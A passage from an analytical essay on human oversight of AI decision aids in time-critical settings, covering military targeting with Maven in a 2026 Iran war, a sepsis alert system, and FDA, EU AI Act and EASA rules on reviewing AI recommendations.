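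According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The Navy's investigation, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), found that the ship's commander had "low situational awareness" and that the team couldn't help restore it. The warnings were an independent identification and a plea from the people under fire, both much clearer than a heatmap. Poor coordination seems to have been at least as much of a problem as any on-screen label.

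Similar errors have continued. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 in December. The US military is still investigating the December case.

### A hospital alert with override counts

Hospitals can count overrides more easily than armies can, because clinicians respond to thousands of alerts. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) checks patients' records, including vital signs and laboratory results, for signs of sepsis. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) analyses two years of its use at five hospitals.

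The system flagged 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Doctors and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of all its alerts and confirmed 38% of those, so they evaluated but didn't confirm about 55% of all alerts. The alert page showed findings that had contributed to the warning and asked whether the clinician suspected an infection. Clinicians could also examine the patient, so they could use information the software didn't have when overriding an alert.

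These percentages don't show whether, in the 55 unconfirmed alerts, clinicians correctly overrode false alarms or dismissed patients who needed treatment. The study also didn't compare alerts with and without the contributing findings, so it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the alert.

The time scale is also much longer than in air defence. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert, responded later or never responded. This comparison adjusts for how ill the patients were, but part of the difference may still arise because obvious cases are easier both to confirm and to treat quickly.

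### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, to help choose targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven analyses intelligence reports and data from satellites, drones, radars and other sensors. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* adds that Anthropic's model Claude provided a reasoning layer in Maven.

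The Washington Institute reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. That averages one every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the whole period. These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a target, since staff worked in parallel and could have prepared many targets in advance. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds.

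Software that assembles evidence in seconds could give operators more time to check it, but commanders can also use the time saved to strike more targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein said that militaries were using these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that operators' review time was "exceedingly small".

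Feldstein was also a witness at a hearing on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, announced the hearing in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) as an examination of military AI's effects on human rights. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

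The best-documented error of the war is the strike on an elementary school in Minab on the first day. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. US databases still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. Target vetting, an optional step, checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it remains unclear whether anyone started it.

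*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's review. Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't. A 2018 satellite image already showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings.

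The Pentagon hasn't released its investigation, so the public doesn't know what the reviewers saw on their screens. A feature attribution alone would probably not have exposed the mistake. If the recommendation depended on the database entry, a faithful display would have marked that entry as important, just as it would for a real base. The age of the entry and a recent image would have been more useful. Checking them would have taken time, but a school with a playground is much easier to recognise than a flaw in a model's reasoning.

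The changes made after the strike follow this approach. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, also based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that let Maven reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones. Maven still can't correct the official databases, and commanders decide on strikes. The flags provide a second check on the evidence but don't explain the first recommendation. They could help reviewers catch more errors, but reviewers could also take the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound.

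Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries need to assess the effects of operations involving AI. Otherwise they can't tell whether their tools make things better or worse. Such an assessment would include counts of correct and needless overrides, but no such counts are public for Maven.

A different kind of AI error nearly caused a clash with China. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The error was in generated text, so the case is not evidence about heatmaps or sensor classifiers. Officials stopped the operation after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence,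 according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Keating notes that it isn't clear exactly how they found the error. A return to the sources seems to have stopped the operation when military planes were already in the air.

Schuler also describes the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which require systems to be traceable and personnel to exercise appropriate judgment. But CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI output. Civilian regulators have written more specific rules about what people need in order to check a recommendation.

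### The FDA and time-critical decisions

Under US law, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires the software to let health care professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" doesn't meet one of the criteria for exemption from regulation, because the clinician probably won't have "sufficient time" to check the basis for the recommendation. A company therefore can't expect to exempt an urgent alarm by adding an explanation, even a faithful one.

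The FDA bases this on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence would have made the second kind of error. The FDA holds that urgency makes the bias worse because people don't have time to consider other information. This fits the experiment with alien puzzles, in which a timer raised overreliance when the advice came first.

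The FDA's guidance isn't legally binding, and it doesn't ban software for urgent decisions. Software that fails any of the four criteria remains a medical device, which the FDA can review for safety and effectiveness. The guidance doesn't specify what such a device must show its users.

Most software that reads medical sensors would be a device even without the time limit, because the first criterion rules out software that analyses medical images or patterns in signals, such as a heart trace or the readings of a continuous glucose monitor. Prescience, the low-oxygen warning system, would presumably fail both that criterion and the time limit, because it analyses a stream of monitor readings and its warnings are urgent. The time limit matters more for software that uses single results, such as one blood test.

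It is unclear how short a time counts as critical. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA moved its limit on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but still didn't define it. In one example, the FDA is lenient toward software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but not toward software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. If urgency is the reason, the limit could cover decisions a doctor has hours to make, far longer than a drone operator has.

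For software that does allow time for review, the FDA recommends telling clinicians how developers tested the algorithm and whether its data represent their own patients, in addition to the reasons for a particular output. It also recommends that the display identify missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. This would reveal the dead camera in the earlier drone example, which the attributions did not show.

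The FDA is deciding whether software can go unregulated because a clinician will catch its mistakes, and a clue that only sometimes helps isn't enough for that purpose. The FDA's standard may be too high for judging usefulness more generally. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's argument implies that a clue that takes two seconds to read may improve a decision without allowing anyone to review its whole basis.

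### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid to understanding the output, but it doesn't require feature attributions or any other particular method.

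Article 14 of the EU AI Act has no separate provision for decisions that leave too little time for review. Oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that a ten-second decision needs a different safeguard. But a provider could also read the article as requiring only a clear display, a trained operator and an override button, even though a trained operator with both tools can still accept most of the system's errors.

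The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not change much, judging by the vehicle experiment in which a reminder to check carefully didn't help.

The Act, as passed in 2024, applies these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 wouldn't govern a system like Maven.

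Article 14 also mostly does not apply directly to aviation products, although EU aviation rules have to take its requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, at a suitable level of detail and "with appropriate timing". Under this guidance, developers should choose the timing according to how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the explanation could affect operations.

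EASA thus treats lack of time as a design problem, whereas the FDA treats it as a reason to doubt that independent review will happen. Under EASA's approach, a developer could show a controller a single alert during a conflict and save the full explanation for afterwards. The controllers in the Toulouse simulator similarly said that the heatmap suited training and planning better than live control. An explanation given afterwards comes too late for that decision, but it could help operators learn when the system tends to fail.

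The word "appropriate" leaves developers with the hardest part, which is making sure that an explanation helps operators tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Operators can receive an explanation on time and understand it without getting any better at this. None of the three documents requires developers to compare operators' correct and needless overrides with and without the explanation.

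EU law requires more than an explanation when AI identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a face. Article 14 generally forbids acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Like the checks that worked in the field, the rule depends on people going back to the evidence. Verification takes time, so the rule would be hard to apply to a drone that is seconds away.
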